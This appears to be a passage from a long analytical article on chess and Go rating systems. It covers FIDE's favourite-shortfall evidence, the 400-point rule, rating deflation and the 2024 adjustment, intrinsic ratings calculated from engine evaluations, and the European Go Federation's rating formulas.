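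Sonas's ratings also predicted players' monthly scores better than FIDE's system in all 60 months from 1997 to 2001. His formula also raised K from 10 to 24 and included rapid and blitz games, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the straight line. In one of his examples, Bu Xiangzhi scored 12.5 points from 18 games in April 2000, where the Elo system had predicted 10.25 and Sonas's 11.75. Bu was the favourite on average, so switching to the straight line should have lowered his expected score, and the better prediction almost certainly came from a more up-to-date rating.

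### The full FIDE records

FIDE used to receive only each player's total score from a tournament. After rule changes in 2006 and 2008, it began collecting the results of individual games, which allowed a much larger test. *The Elo rating system* (Sonas, 2011) analysed 1.54 million games from October 2007 to August 2010, nearly all the games FIDE rated in that period.

He dropped the straight line as a result. His earlier data had included only strong players, and games between players rated at least 2200 still followed a straight line in the new data. But those games made up less than a fifth of the total, and the full set followed an S-shaped curve.

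That curve was flatter than Elo's. Elo's table predicts 80% for favourites with a 240-point lead, but they scored about 76%, the prediction for a 200-point lead. It predicts 73% for a 180-point lead, but those favourites scored about 70%, the prediction for 150 points. In both cases the players performed as if the gap were five-sixths as large. Sonas found that multiplying every gap by 5/6 made the curve fit well across the whole range.

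For rating differences up to 200 points, this flatter curve stays within about one percentage point of his old line. At 300 points, the line predicts that the higher-rated player will score 85%, while the curve predicts 81%, so the choice between them matters mainly in uneven games.

Berg found the same bias in 2.1 million games between players rated at least 2000. For each game, he subtracted the Elo prediction from White's actual score, then used a regression to see how this error changed with the rating gap. Moving first adds about four percentage points to White's score on average. In Berg's model, the bias against favourites cancels this advantage when White is rated 417 points higher, so the bias at that gap is also about four points. The model makes the bias grow in proportion to the gap, which can only be approximately right, since no favourite can score more than 100%.

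Chess engines showed the opposite pattern. In nearly 100,000 games between engines rated above 2900, favourites scored more than the formula predicts. In Berg's model, an engine rated 3400 playing White against one rated 3200 performs as if it were rated 119 points higher. White's advantage accounts for only about 39 of those points.

### A growing shortfall

The shortfall among human players was larger in later FIDE games. Ben-Moshe and Genesove estimated scores from classical games played between March 2015 and February 2020, averaging over White and Black and letting the estimates vary freely with the players' ratings. At a gap of 200 points, the formula predicts that the favourite will score 76% at every level. Favourites actually scored 67.8% when the two ratings averaged 1700, 70.3% at 2000 and 72.3% at 2300.

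In Milvang's curves, by contrast, favourites score better among weaker players. But Milvang used the same divisor for everyone, even though a larger one fitted players around 2100 better. A larger divisor would have lowered favourites' scores at that level. Ben-Moshe and Genesove's estimates are therefore a better guide to how the shortfall changes with strength.

Sonas (2020), in *What's Wrong With the Elo System?*, showed what the bias means for someone choosing a tournament. He imagined a player rated 1950 with a K-factor of 20, and predicted this player's scores from real games in 2017–2019 involving players rated 1900 to 1999:

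| Opponents' ratings | Elo prediction | Actual score | Rating change over ten games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1400–1699 | 89.0% | 81.5% | -15 |
| 1600–1899 | 74.4% | 68.3% | -12 |
| 2000–2299 | 25.7% | about 30% | +9 |

The player could win the weakest tournament and still lose rating points. Sonas found the same pattern throughout the rating list, though it was weaker at the top. It was strongest at gaps of 200 to 400 points, and worst when players rated 1600 to 1799 faced opponents rated 1300 to 1499. He thought the problem was getting worse every year.

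### Wrong curve, luck or old ratings

In the 2007–2010 data, the curve fits once every rating gap is shrunk by a sixth. Rescaling the ratings would not fix a curve with the wrong shape, so this suggests that the S-shape is about right and that the ratings are too spread out.

Ratings should not stay too spread out, though, because Elo's rule takes points from favourites who score below expectation. The correction is slow, because players in the middle of the list lose points to weaker opponents and win them back from stronger ones. It should still reduce the favourites' shortfall over the years, but the shortfall has grown, so something must keep spreading the ratings out. Sonas argued in 2020 that a new table would not fix the problem, because the ratings would adjust to it.

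Luck is one possible cause, since it makes rating gaps wider on average than the true gaps in skill. Unlike Elo's formula, Glicko's corrects for this.

A rough calculation suggests that luck is too small to explain the whole shortfall:

1. When Sonas did his 2011 study, FIDE used K-factors of 10, 15 and 25. By the formula for random error derived earlier, the largest of these gives an error of about 47 points.
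2. The standard deviation of ratings in Ben-Moshe and Genesove's earlier games is 266 points.
3. If pairings depend only on ratings, luck shrinks the average true gap by the ratio of the two variances, 47²/266², or about 3%.
4. To shrink gaps by a sixth, the typical error would have to be about 109 points.

Errors that large are plausible for newcomers, since a rating based on five games has a standard error of 126 points by Elo's figures. But for established players, luck would have to be more than twice as large as the formula implies to produce such errors.

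Out-of-date ratings could distort predictions more, because their errors mostly go in one direction. *The origin and accuracy of ELO rating* (Levanzov, 2026) describes how this happened after the Covid-19 pandemic, when many people who had taken up chess online entered over-the-board tournaments. Many started with ratings below their true strength and then kept improving, so their opponents scored less than the formula predicted. If low-rated players are underrated more often than high-rated ones, the rating gaps between them will overstate the differences in strength. The pandemic cannot be the original cause, since Sonas had found a shortfall ten years earlier, but there were fast-improving beginners then too.

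Games between equally rated players could help distinguish these explanations. Every symmetrical curve predicts a score of 50% in such games. If the rating errors come only from luck, a large group of juniors should score close to 50% against adults with the same ratings. If the juniors' ratings are out of date, they should score clearly more. Games between veterans with long, stable records would test the curve, because their ratings should contain little error of either kind. If favourites still scored less than predicted in those games, the curve would be the likely cause.

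The published averages don't divide players this way, but they provide some indirect evidence. The Milwaukee games show that favourites don't always score below the prediction, even when the rating gap is wide. The shortfall is largest among weaker players, who probably include more fast improvers. Luck could also explain part of that, since FIDE gives newcomers a higher K-factor, which makes chance results move their ratings more.

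The games after the pandemic provide a better clue. Between September 2021 and November 2023, favourites with a 200-point lead scored another one to three percentage points less than before. But Ben-Moshe and Genesove found almost no change when they looked only at pairs of players who had met both before and after the pandemic. If the game itself had changed so that favourites found it harder to win, those pairs should have shown the change too. A change in who was playing whom, or in how accurate their ratings were, is a more likely explanation. (Pairs who keep meeting for years are not typical of all players, so this evidence isn't decisive.)

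The engine results fit the same explanation, because a particular version of an engine never improves, so its rating can't fall behind its strength. But engine ratings come from a separate pool, and a shortage of underrated beginners would not by itself make favourites score more than predicted. Out-of-date ratings seem the most likely main cause of the shortfall among humans, with luck making it somewhat worse.

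### What happens beyond 400 points

Under the 400-point rule, FIDE treats wider rating gaps as exactly 400 points, which caps a favourite's expected score at 92%. The limit was 350 points until about 2009. According to Sonas, FIDE introduced the rule to encourage grandmasters to play in open tournaments, where they often meet much weaker opponents.

Another reason for the rule, according to Levanzov, is that it protects top players from losing many points in a single upset, but the protection is small. With K = 10, a grandmaster who loses to a player rated 800 points lower drops 9.2 points under the rule and 10 without it. The rule helps a grandmaster who keeps winning much more, because every win earns at least 0.8 points, however weak the opponent.

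In Sonas's 2011 data, favourites rated exactly 400 points above their opponents scored 88.2% in 836 games, below the 92% they needed to keep their ratings under the cap. At gaps of 700 to 900 points they scored between 98% and 100%. If we shrink every gap by a sixth, the curve predicts that favourites will score 92% at a gap of about 480 points. Under the cap, they would therefore tend to lose rating points at gaps between 400 and 480 points and gain them at larger gaps. Sonas estimated that favourites could gain 5 to 10 points from every ten games against opponents at least 700 points weaker.

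A reader who commented on Sonas's article as DanIGannon suggested that these free points might have caused the shortfall. Strong players who beat much weaker opponents would become overrated and then score below expectations in their other games. The argument is sound, and it means that games with rating differences above 400 points can distort the predictions for ordinary pairings. But favourites between 400 and 480 points ahead were losing points under the same rule, so the total effect depends on how many of these games had differences below 480 points and how many had differences above it.

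There is too little data to tell whether the normal or the logistic curve fits better at these gaps. Shrinking a gap of 700 points by a sixth gives 583, for which the normal curve predicts 98.0% and the logistic curve 96.6%. Favourites scored 98.1% at exactly 700 points, but in only 53 games, so one more loss would have lowered their score by almost two percentage points.

### Four versions of the rule

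TarjeiJS describes FIDE's repeated changes to the rule in *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points*. Until the end of 2021, the rule applied to every game with a rating gap above 400 points. From January 2022, a player could benefit from it only once per tournament, in the game with the largest gap. FIDE removed that restriction in March 2024. In October 2025, it abolished the rule for players rated 2650 and above.

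FIDE made the last change in response to Hikaru Nakamura's pursuit of rating points in September 2025. His 11 wins, some against opponents rated as low as 1800, earned him nine points, almost exactly the 8.8 (11 × 0.8) that the cap would give.

FIDE said it made the amendment for accuracy and fairness, because elite players' rating changes should reflect their results against "a pool of statistically equal opponents". The change affected about 70 grandmasters. Emil Sutovsky, FIDE's chief executive, wanted to stop "farming", or collecting rating points from much weaker players. He chose 2650 because players at that level rarely meet low-rated opponents, while grandmasters rated between 2500 and 2650 mostly play in large opens and would suffer without the cap.

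### Thirteen games against weaker opponents

Removing the cap makes ratings more accurate only if the uncapped prediction is closer to real results. Sonas tested this in a calculation published by ChessBase. Between January 2022 and April 2023, players rated 2600 to 2799 scored 192 points in 199 games (96.5%) against opponents rated below 2000.

Suppose a grandmaster rated 2650 plays 13 games against opponents rated 1900. The gap is 750 points, at which FIDE's table gives an expected score of 100%. The logistic formula gives 98.7%. With K = 10, the grandmaster's rating would change as follows:

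| Method | Expected score | Change after 12.5 points | Change after 13 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400-point cap | 11.96 | +5.4 | +10.4 |
| 500-point cap | 12.48 | +0.2 | +5.2 |
| 600-point cap | 12.74 | -2.4 | +2.6 |
| Logistic curve, no cap | 12.83 | -3.3 | +1.7 |
| FIDE's table, no cap | 13.00 | -5.0 | 0 |

With a typical result, the grandmaster gained about five points under the old rule and loses about five under the new one, so FIDE replaced one bias with its opposite. The grandmaster also can't gain anything by winning every game. Sonas called these effects together a clear disincentive to play in opens.

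The 199 games are a small sample, with a margin of error of about one percentage point either way, and the rating gaps varied. But every gap was above 600 points, where FIDE's table predicts a score of at least 98%, or 195 points from 199 games. The logistic curve comes closer, though it also seems to overestimate the favourite's score slightly at a gap of 750 points. Favourites also scored less than predicted in Sonas's 2020 study, where players rated in the 1900s scored about 97% against those rated 1000 to 1099, a gap of roughly 900 points.

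Bartlomiej Macieja, a Polish grandmaster and longstanding critic of FIDE's rating rules, made this objection when the change was announced. He argued that the Elo formula underestimates weaker players' chances at very large rating gaps, so a rule without a cap will make elite players lose points on average. He also complained that FIDE had published no analysis of the consequences. Sutovsky admitted that nobody had run simulations, but said they weren't necessary. He defended the professional chess knowledge of the task force that made the decision, which was drawn from FIDE's Qualification Commission and Management Board.

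Sonas suggested a cap of 500 or 600 points instead. These caps correspond to expected scores of 96% and 98%, on either side of the 96.5% that strong players actually achieved, and a player with a perfect score would still gain rating points. In 2020 he had preferred a cap of 600 or 700 points for the whole rating list. Either proposal would have greatly reduced the points gained by farming. With a 600-point cap, Nakamura would have gained at least 2.2 points from his 11 wins, and probably not much more.

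Sonas had no big problem with FIDE's decision, but he disliked the sudden break at 2650. In the example, the old cap still applies to a player rated 2649, who gains about five points for scoring 12.5, while a player rated 2650 loses five for the same score. The rule also treats the two players in a game differently. The grandmaster's expected score is 100%, but the opponent's rating is still calculated with a gap of 400 points and an expected score of 8%. When the grandmaster wins, the opponent loses points and the grandmaster gains none.

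For rapid and blitz chess, FIDE had already chosen a different solution. Since December 2024, a game has not counted for ratings if the gap is at least 600 points and either player is rated above 2600. FIDE's software did not apply this rule until September 2025, when the correction took points away from the grandmasters Oleksandr Bortnyk and Daniel Naroditsky. Bortnyk accused FIDE of stealing them. Sutovsky blamed a technical error and said that most of Bortnyk's gains in recent years had come from hundreds of games against players rated nearly 1,000 points below him. Excluding such games removes the incentive to farm points from much weaker players without requiring an accurate prediction of the results, but a grandmaster who loses one of these games loses no rating points.

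## What a rating point means in different years and player pools

By 2023, FIDE's ratings exaggerated the differences between weaker players so much that the federation decided to change the rating of almost everyone below 2000. It could do this because ratings aren't tied to a fixed standard. They only measure players relative to others in the pool, which keeps changing.

A game between players with equal K-factors transfers points from one to the other, leaving the total number of points on the list unchanged. The total changes mainly when players join or leave the list, when opponents have different K-factors, or when the federation adds points to players' ratings. For example, FIDE gave 100 points to almost every woman on its list in 1987 (Howard, 2026, *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*).

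### How a newcomer lowers other people's ratings

Suppose ten players of equal and unchanging strength are all rated 1600. An eleventh player who is just as good joins with a first rating of 1400. Everyone has a K-factor of 20.

1. The formula gives the newcomer an expected score of 24%, but the newcomer scores 50%.
2. At first, each game therefore moves an average of 0.26 × 20 = 5.2 points from an established player to the newcomer. The transfer shrinks as the gap closes.
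3. It stops, on average, when all eleven ratings are equal. The total is 10 × 1600 + 1400 = 17,400, so everyone ends up near 1582.

Nobody has become weaker, but players of the same strength are now rated 18 points lower, which is called deflation. If the newcomer now gives up chess, they take the 182 points they gained out of the pool, and the other ten players stay at 1582.

A higher K-factor for newcomers reduces the deflation. With K = 40, the newcomer gains two points for every point an opponent loses, and everyone settles near 1590. The total grows by 95 points even though ratings have deflated, so a pool's total points don't show whether its ratings have inflated or deflated.

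An accurate first rating doesn't prevent deflation either. If the newcomer really plays at 1400 strength and then improves to 1600, the ten established players still lose 18 points each. Two juniors who improve together and play only each other keep the same ratings, and their later opponents lose points because of the improvement. Declining players have the opposite effect, because they lose points to people who have not improved.

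The rating floor, the lowest rating a federation publishes, affects who joins the rating list. FIDE's list originally required 2205 for men. A player of 2150 strength could get onto the list only after an unusually good run, and would then tend to lose points to opponents. FIDE lowered the floor in steps from 1993, reaching 1000 at the end of 2012, which let in many more beginners and children with most of their improvement ahead of them. Howard counts 555 players on the first list and around 560,000 in July 2026.

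### Why FIDE's scale stretched downwards

In *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, Sonas (2024) blames the deflation of FIDE ratings mainly on the formula for first ratings. Between 2010 and 2013, players who started between 1100 and 1199 gained an average of 22 points in their next 15 games, so their first ratings were probably too low. Players who started above 2000 lost points, so their first ratings were probably too high. The two errors roughly cancelled until about 2015, when low first ratings started to become far more common.

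After that, newcomers took points from weak established players, who became underrated and took points from their own opponents. The next newcomers got their first ratings from games against these underrated players, so they started even lower for the same strength. Masters mostly play each other, so the loss of points reached them last, and their ratings hardly changed while those at the bottom of the scale fell.

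In the five years before the adjustment, favourites with a 200-point lead scored 68% instead of the predicted 76%. Players rated near 1000 scored 19% against players rated near 1400, instead of the predicted 8%. Sonas estimated that the range from 1000 to 2000 contained only about 600 points' worth of playing strength. If we take ratings from 2000 to 2400 at face value, the range from 1000 to 2400 contained about 1,000 points' worth instead of 1,400. The true figure was slightly lower, because masters' ratings were also somewhat too far apart.

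In an earlier report with the same title, Sonas (2023) reached the figure of 600 in several ways, one of which was to count class intervals. Players who scored 24% against opponents rated 2000 should have been rated 1800, one class interval lower, but they were rated around 1700. Those who scored 24% against opponents rated 1700 were around 1390, and by extrapolation those who would score 24% against opponents rated 1390 were around 1000. The range from 1000 to 2000 should have contained five class intervals of 200 points, but it contained only three, or 600 points.

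Comments from Bartlomiej Macieja led Sonas to check whether his results merely reflected juniors improving and older players declining. He repeated the analysis using only games from 2022 and 2023 in which both players were between 20 and 38, an age range in which players had scored as expected in earlier years. He sorted players rated below 2000 into groups 200 points wide. At every level, players scored 34% against the next group up, which corresponds to a gap of 117 points.

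Among these adults, rating differences needed to shrink by 38%, compared with about 42% for players of all ages. Juniors who are still improving therefore directly explain only a small part of the shortfall. Their past opponents may explain more, as Sonas argues. But the age limits don't remove every out-of-date rating, because a 25-year-old rated 1100 could easily be an improving beginner. The problem was also growing, since the same calculation for 2019–2021 gave 32%.

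The evidence for deflation among masters is weaker. Every January from 2010 to 2024, FIDE's list had between 20,000 and 21,000 players rated at least 2200, although the number of weaker players grew enormously. Sonas thinks deflation must have kept the newcomers' ratings down. But in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, Regan, Macieja and Haworth predicted in 2011 that the number of masters would level off at about 22,250, using a model of population growth that involves no deflation. The number has also fallen slightly each year since 2018. Their model doesn't predict this fall, so it is better evidence of deflation than the plateau, though the pandemic makes some of those years hard to interpret.

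### The adjustment of March 2024

On 1 March 2024 FIDE raised the ratings of about 350,000 players, some 85% of its list. Everyone below 2000 gained

0.40 × (2000 - rating)

| Old rating | Points added | New rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 400 | 1400 |
| 1400 | 240 | 1640 |
| 1600 | 160 | 1760 |
| 1800 | 80 | 1880 |
| 2000 | 0 | 2000 |

The players kept their order, but every rating gap below 2000 shrank by 40%. Two players rated 1800 and 1600 before the change were now 120 points apart instead of 200. The stronger player's expected score fell from 76% to 67%, close to what such favourites had been scoring.

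Sonas tested the plan by applying it to ratings from January 2022 and recalculating the games that followed. The plan removed about two-thirds of the shortfall in favourites' scores. The rest remained largely because he left ratings above 2000 alone, to avoid disturbing titles and professional players. He estimated that deflation had removed about 110 million points from the list and that the adjustment put back about 70 million.

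FIDE also tried to stop the problem from coming back by raising the rating floor to 1400 and adding two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800 to every newcomer's results. A newcomer who scores one point from five games against opponents rated 1500 has a performance rating of 1260. The two draws raise the score to 2 out of 7 and the average opposition to 1586, which gives a first rating of about 1428.

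Otto Milvang, whose curves for FIDE games appeared in earlier sections, wrote a 12-page response to the plan. According to TarjeiJS, in *FIDE Adjusts Ratings For 350,000 Players In Major Change*, he objected that talented juniors would still gain rating points from established players. He also thought the new floor would make ratings between 1400 and 1600 highly unreliable, and wanted no floor.

Sonas partly agreed about the juniors, since their games against each other still add no points to the pool. Chess Scotland avoids this by adding points to a junior's rating before it calculates the opponent's expected score. If two juniors with equal ratings draw, both ratings go up. Sonas did not recommend this because he wanted players to be able to calculate their own ratings.

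Results since the adjustment are mixed. Ghita's *FIDE Ratings Revisited* (2025) reports that the average rating fell by about one point a month between March 2024 and June 2025, and treats this as continued deflation. But newcomers could also explain the fall. About 3,500 joined each month, on a list of roughly 420,000. If their first ratings were 120 points below average, they would lower the average by one point a month even if no existing player lost points. Ghita's later figures are more informative. They show that players under 18 have gained points more slowly since the adjustment, which suggests that they now start closer to their true strength. The clearest test would be to repeat Sonas's comparison of actual and expected scores on games played since March 2024.

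### One list, many national pools

Milvang's other objection was that the adjustment ignores differences between countries. The average rating was 1803 in Germany and 1298 in India, and he considered it impossible to say how much of that gap reflected a difference in playing strength. FIDE's formula gave an underrated Indian player and a correctly rated German player the same number of points if both were rated 1300.

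The same rating can continue to represent different playing strengths in different countries because most players rarely play foreigners. Ghita reports in *Why chess ratings don't mean what they used to* that more than 80% of FIDE-rated games in 2025 were between players from the same federation. If a whole country improves, its players' results against each other stay the same, and so do their ratings.

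An extreme case is the Indian player Velpula Sarayu, who was rated 1845 when she beat several much higher-rated players at a tournament in Spain in July 2023. In *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (2023), Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess ratings, estimated her real strength at 2398, using a formula for how much young players had improved while the pandemic kept them away from rated games. She had played 15 rated events in India since that break, but her rating had fallen slightly. Regan points out that a player who holds their own against opponents underrated by 400 points will stay underrated by 400 points. In Spain, each of her master-level opponents lost about five points because her rating was too low.

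Ghita estimated the size of these differences from nearly 200,000 international games played in 2025. Vietnamese players performed 101 points above their ratings and Chinese players 100 points above, while Swiss and Austrian players performed 64 points below. At face value, a Vietnamese player should score 72% against an Austrian with the same rating. But the estimate depends on who travels. Parents are more likely to pay for a tournament abroad if their child is improving quickly, so the Vietnamese players in these games may be more underrated than those who stay at home.

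### Rating moves instead of results

Engines offer a way to measure strength without using results. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, developed a method that judges a player's moves:

1. An engine evaluates the possible moves in each position, in units of a pawn. Regan and Haworth used Rybka 3, and left out the first eight moves of each game and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead.
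2. A formula converts these evaluations into the probability that a player chooses each move. If the best move has probability p₀, a move that is worse by δ has probability p₀ raised to the power e^((δ/s)^c). The evaluations are on a scale that shrinks differences when one side is already ahead.
3. The numbers s and c describe the player. A small s means that the player notices small differences between moves, and a large c means that the player rarely chooses very bad ones. Regan and Haworth estimated both from games between players with almost the same rating, for example within 10 points of 2500.
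4. Any other set of games then has its own s and c, which convert back into a rating.

Suppose a level position has only two sensible moves, and one is a full pawn worse than the other. With the values estimated from games of 2006–2009, a player rated 2500 chooses the worse move 13% of the time and a player rated 1800 chooses it 20% of the time. Detecting a difference this small takes many moves, but a professional who plays 50 games a year makes well over a thousand, so the method has much more data than a system that counts only results.

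Single tournaments can still be misleading. Garry Kasparov's moves at Linares earned an intrinsic rating of 2813 in 1993 and 2481 in 1994, and he had certainly not become 332 points weaker in a year. Averages over many players are more reliable. Regan and colleagues compared players from three periods, using the later games to set the scale:

| Official rating | Intrinsic rating, 1976–79 | 1991–94 | 2006–09 |
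|---|---|---|---|
| 2600 | 2609 | 2609 | 2589 |
| 2500 | 2547 | 2537 | 2528 |
| 2400 | 2406 | 2406 | 2435 |
| 2300 | 2257 | 2248 | 2304 |

If ratings had inflated, players from the 1970s would have played better than later players with the same rating. They played better at 2500 and 2600, by about 20 points, but worse at 2300 and 2400. The differences are small and in opposite directions, so there is no sign of general inflation.

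A simpler measure suggests deflation in the years that followed. Voigt (2021), in *The Elo ratings*, describes how he and Dirk Sebastian used Stockfish to measure how much worse each move was than the engine's choice in more than 300,000 games. For players with similar ratings, the average error hardly changed between 1993 and 2004. It then fell, after FIDE had lowered the rating floor to 1600. On average, players in 2019 made smaller errors than players with the same rating in 2000.

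Voigt attributes the pattern to underrated juniors, but it would also appear if everyone had learned to play better, since a shared improvement leaves ratings unchanged. Players may also have learned from engines to choose moves that engines prefer, which would lower their measured error more than it improved their results. The fall in errors is good evidence that players with the same rating now play more accurately, but it is weaker evidence of the cause.

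Regan's measurements also support the 2024 adjustment. Above 2000, the share of moves that match the engine's first choice rises almost linearly with rating. Below 2000 the graph bends, and extending the straight line downwards would move a rating of 1000 to nearly 1400. A related measure gave about 1335. This agrees well with Sonas's figure, although Regan's method uses no game results. The argument assumes that the line should stay straight below 2000, which the Elo model does not require.

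In *CSE702 Week 2+* (2025), Regan checked the ratings again after the adjustment. In the second half of 2024, the share of matching moves followed a straight line, but the average error followed a curve, possibly because FIDE had raised the weakest players' ratings too far. By January 2025 both followed straight lines, and Regan said the correction was "in good order". However, he doubted the new floor of 1400 because some players made more mistakes than a 1400-rated player should. He thought their ratings should be able to fall to 1200 or lower.

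Before the adjustment, Regan had made a more radical proposal to reset every rating on the list using move quality. One reader of his blog replied that only human play should determine human ratings, and that computer chess was a different game. Regan answered that the engine would set only the starting ratings, and game results would determine ratings after that.

### Which ratings can we compare?

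Ratings are most comparable between active players who regularly face the same opponents. A 100-point gap between two such players today is a reasonable basis for a prediction, apart from the random errors and the favourites' shortfall discussed in earlier sections. For players from different countries who seldom play abroad, an error in the national pools' ratings could be as large as the gap.

Comparing separate rating lists requires players who appear on both, and the result may not apply to other players. Regan and colleagues analysed 21 players' games against strong opposition at the 2011 Canadian Open. The players' average rating was 2412 on the FIDE list and 2516 on the Canadian list, while their average intrinsic rating, calculated from their moves, was 2459. The FIDE ratings seemed too low and the Canadian ratings too high, at least for these players in that week.

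We can compare FIDE ratings from before and after March 2024 by applying FIDE's adjustment formula to the older rating. A player rated 1700 in 2023 and 1800 now appears to have gained 100 points, but the adjustment alone raised 1700 to 1820, so the player has lost 20 points on the new scale.

No formula does the same for ratings that are decades apart. Each rating describes a player's lead over his own contemporaries, so the 97-point gap between Magnus Carlsen's best rating of 2882 and Bobby Fischer's best of 2785 doesn't mean that Carlsen would score 64% against the Fischer of 1972. In 1981, Anatoly Karpov led the list with 2695. In July 2026, 35 players were above 2700.

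Whether that counts as inflation depends on whether we want a rating to measure rank or skill. A player rated 2700 was once a contender for the world championship. The same rating now indicates a lower rank, but it seems to indicate no less skill. In 2011 Regan and colleagues found that all of the more than forty players then rated above 2700 chose moves at least as well as Karpov and Viktor Korchnoi had in their prime.

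The difference between rank and skill is even greater for the nineteenth century. Sonas's historical ratings, which depend on results against contemporaries, put Paul Morphy and Wilhelm Steinitz well above 2700, but the intrinsic ratings calculated from their moves are below 2500. Both figures can be right. Morphy was as far ahead of his rivals as a modern champion is, but he would probably lose to a modern grandmaster, who has had 150 more years of chess to learn from.

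## Go ranks, handicap stones and winning chances

In chess, a rating gap means nothing beyond the results it predicts. When Elo's system reached Go, players already used a scale in which a difference of one rank meant a head start of one stone. Go federations therefore had to fit Elo's curve to a scale they could not change, and the European federation's first attempt was badly inaccurate for most players.

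### Kyu, dan and handicap stones

Beginners at Go start at around 30 kyu, and the number falls as they improve. The next rank after 1 kyu is 1 dan, and the numbers then rise to 7 dan for the strongest amateurs. Professionals have their own dan ranks, which are much closer together in strength.

When players of different ranks meet, the weaker one takes Black and may place extra stones on the board before White's first move. By tradition, a 3 dan gives a 1 dan two stones, which makes the game roughly even. Two players can therefore measure the difference in their strength without a formula or other opponents, by changing the number of stones until each wins half the games.

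In the mid-nineteenth century, people similarly described a chess player's strength by the pieces a master would have to remove to make the game even, according to Labelle's *Elo Win Probability Calculator* (2021). Labelle estimates that a single pawn is worth about 230 rating points to players rated 2200, so the scale was coarse.

The first handicap stone is worth only about half as much as the others. In an even game, Black moves first, and White receives points called komi, usually 6.5 or 7.5, to compensate for moving second. In a "one-stone" game, Black places no extra stone, and White gives up the komi. As Nordic Go Dojo points out, this handicap is worth only the komi, 6.5 points. A full extra move is worth about twice that, because it turns the disadvantage of moving second into the advantage of moving first. A handicap of H stones therefore makes up for a difference of about H - 0.5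 ranks.

### Elo's system reaches Go

The American Go Association used an Elo system with ranks 100 points wide as early as the second half of the 1960s. East Germany followed in 1989. Pratesi's *The Go Ranking System of Arpad Elo* reports that East Germany's Go commission kept the chess curve and found that 100 points per rank fitted the existing ranks best. A player one rank stronger therefore had an expected score of 64%, whether the players were beginners or masters.

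Ales Cieply created the rating system that most European players know. The Czech Go Association adopted it at the beginning of 1998, and the European Go Federation (EGF) has used it for its official ratings since November of that year. In this system, a rating is called a GoR. A 1 dan player is rated 2100, and amateur ranks are 100 points apart, so 20 kyu is 100 and 7 dan is 2700. The European Go Database, which stores the results, now holds 1,174,416 games by 53,672 players.

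Unlike chess rating systems, this one counts games with handicap stones and starts newcomers at the rating for whatever rank they declare. If a player later declares a rank at least two above their previous highest, the database resets their rating to match. Many players know their rank from handicap games at their club, so declared ranks tie the ratings to results from outside the rating pool.

That tie is looser in some countries. The British Go Association's *Player Grading* calculates a player's strength as (rating - 2100)/100 and tells tournaments to use up-to-date ratings when they enter players. The declared rank then comes from the rating, so it can't be used to check whether the rating has drifted.

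### Why a stone decides more games between strong players

Handicap stones and winning chances measure different things. A contributor to the forum thread *Revised European go ratings* pointed out that knowing A beats B in 83% of even games does not tell us the proper handicap. A federation can either publish a table that converts ratings into handicaps or, as the EGF did, stretch the rating scale until 100 points match one stone.

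A player's chance of beating an opponent one stone weaker depends on their level. A 7 dan beats a 6 dan much more reliably than an 11 kyu beats a 12 kyu. This is probably because weak players make many mistakes worth dozens of points, so a one-stone advantage often disappears. As a rough calculation, suppose a stone is worth 13 points at every level and the final margin is normally distributed around its average. The stronger player then wins 57% of games if the standard deviation of the margin is about 70 points, and 75% if it is about 20.

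Professional games continue the pattern. Labelle cites an estimate that one extra point of komi changes Black's share of wins by 3.1 percentage points. Under the same assumptions, that implies a standard deviation of about 13 points.

### The old European formula

Cieply's system allowed for this by changing the slope of the curve. For a gap of D points, the European Go Database gives the weaker player's expected score as

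E = 1 / (1 + e^(D/a))

(The full formula also subtracts a small constant, ε/2, which served to counter deflation.) The number a takes the place of the 173.7 that Elo's formula has when we write it with e instead of 10. It depends on the weaker player's rating r, and the values in the federation's table fit a straight line:

a = 205 - r/20

The parameter *a* fell from 200 at 20 kyu to 70 at 7 dan, and a smaller *a* raises the favourite's expected score for a given rating difference. A favourite who was one rank stronger had an expected score of 62% at 20 kyu and 81% at 7 dan. The factor *con*, which serves as K, also fell, from 116 to 10.

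A handicap of H stones reduces the rating gap D by 100 × (H - 0.5) points. In the federation's example, a player rated 1850 takes five stones against one rated 2400. The handicap is worth 450 points, so the weaker player counts as 2300 and D is 100. With a = 90, the weaker player's expected score is 25%, and a sixth stone would raise it to 50%.

### Favourites who won too rarely

In 2017 Dave de Vos, a Dutch player, obtained the database's records of almost 900,000 games from 12,000 tournaments and compared the predictions with the results. He reported in the same forum thread that favourites won much less often than the formula predicted, except near both ends of the scale. He estimated that a favourite's expected odds of winning were about twice the observed odds.

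A British 4 dan rated 2395 replied that this matched his experience. He usually played 1 and 2 dans at local tournaments, and estimated he needed about seven wins for every loss to keep his rating. Under the old formula, he would indeed need almost eight wins per loss against a player rated 2200.

Labelle reached a similar conclusion from the federation's games of 2006 to 2015. He agreed that a stone's value should depend on rank, but thought the curve made it vary too little and fitted the federation's own statistics badly. He ignored results below about 12 kyu because the database at the time recorded everyone weaker than 20 kyu as 20 kyu, which distorted the results of players just above that rank.

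Chess ratings can adjust to a curve that is too steep by moving closer together. If Go ratings did the same, 100 points would no longer correspond to one stone. De Vos expected the scale to contract towards 1700, the most common rating among opponents, which would lower dan players' ratings.

Improving players also caused deflation, as they do in chess. The commission the European Go Federation set up in 2019 found some evidence that a player ranked 2 dan in 2000 would be only 1 dan in 2020 without having become weaker. According to the federation's *Rating System Commission* (2020), European ranks also no longer matched American, East Asian and online ranks. Comparisons between countries can't show which ranks have drifted, so they are weaker evidence than the win rates.

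### The formula of 2021

The federation replaced the formula on 4 April 2021. Each rating r now has a strength

β(r) = -7 ln(3300 - r)

and the odds of A beating B are e to the power β(A) - β(B). This simplifies to

odds = ((3300 - r_B) / (3300 - r_A))^7

For players rated 2100 and 2000, the distances from 3300 are 1,200 and 1,300. Their ratio is 1.083, and its seventh power is 1.75. Odds of 1.75 to 1 mean an expected score of 64%, the same as for a gap of 97 points in Elo's formula. Here is the same calculation at three levels:

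| Ratings | Ranks | Old formula | New formula | New gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 and 1000 | 12 and 11 kyu | 65% | 57% | 52 |
| 2000 and 2100 | 1 kyu and 1 dan | 72% | 64% | 97 |
| 2600 and 2700 | 6 and 7 dan | 79% | 75% | 187 |

East Germany's figure of 64% was therefore about right for players near 1 dan but wrong for almost everyone else. For the strongest players, the new figure matches the 75% per stone that the developers of the Go program AlphaGo used.

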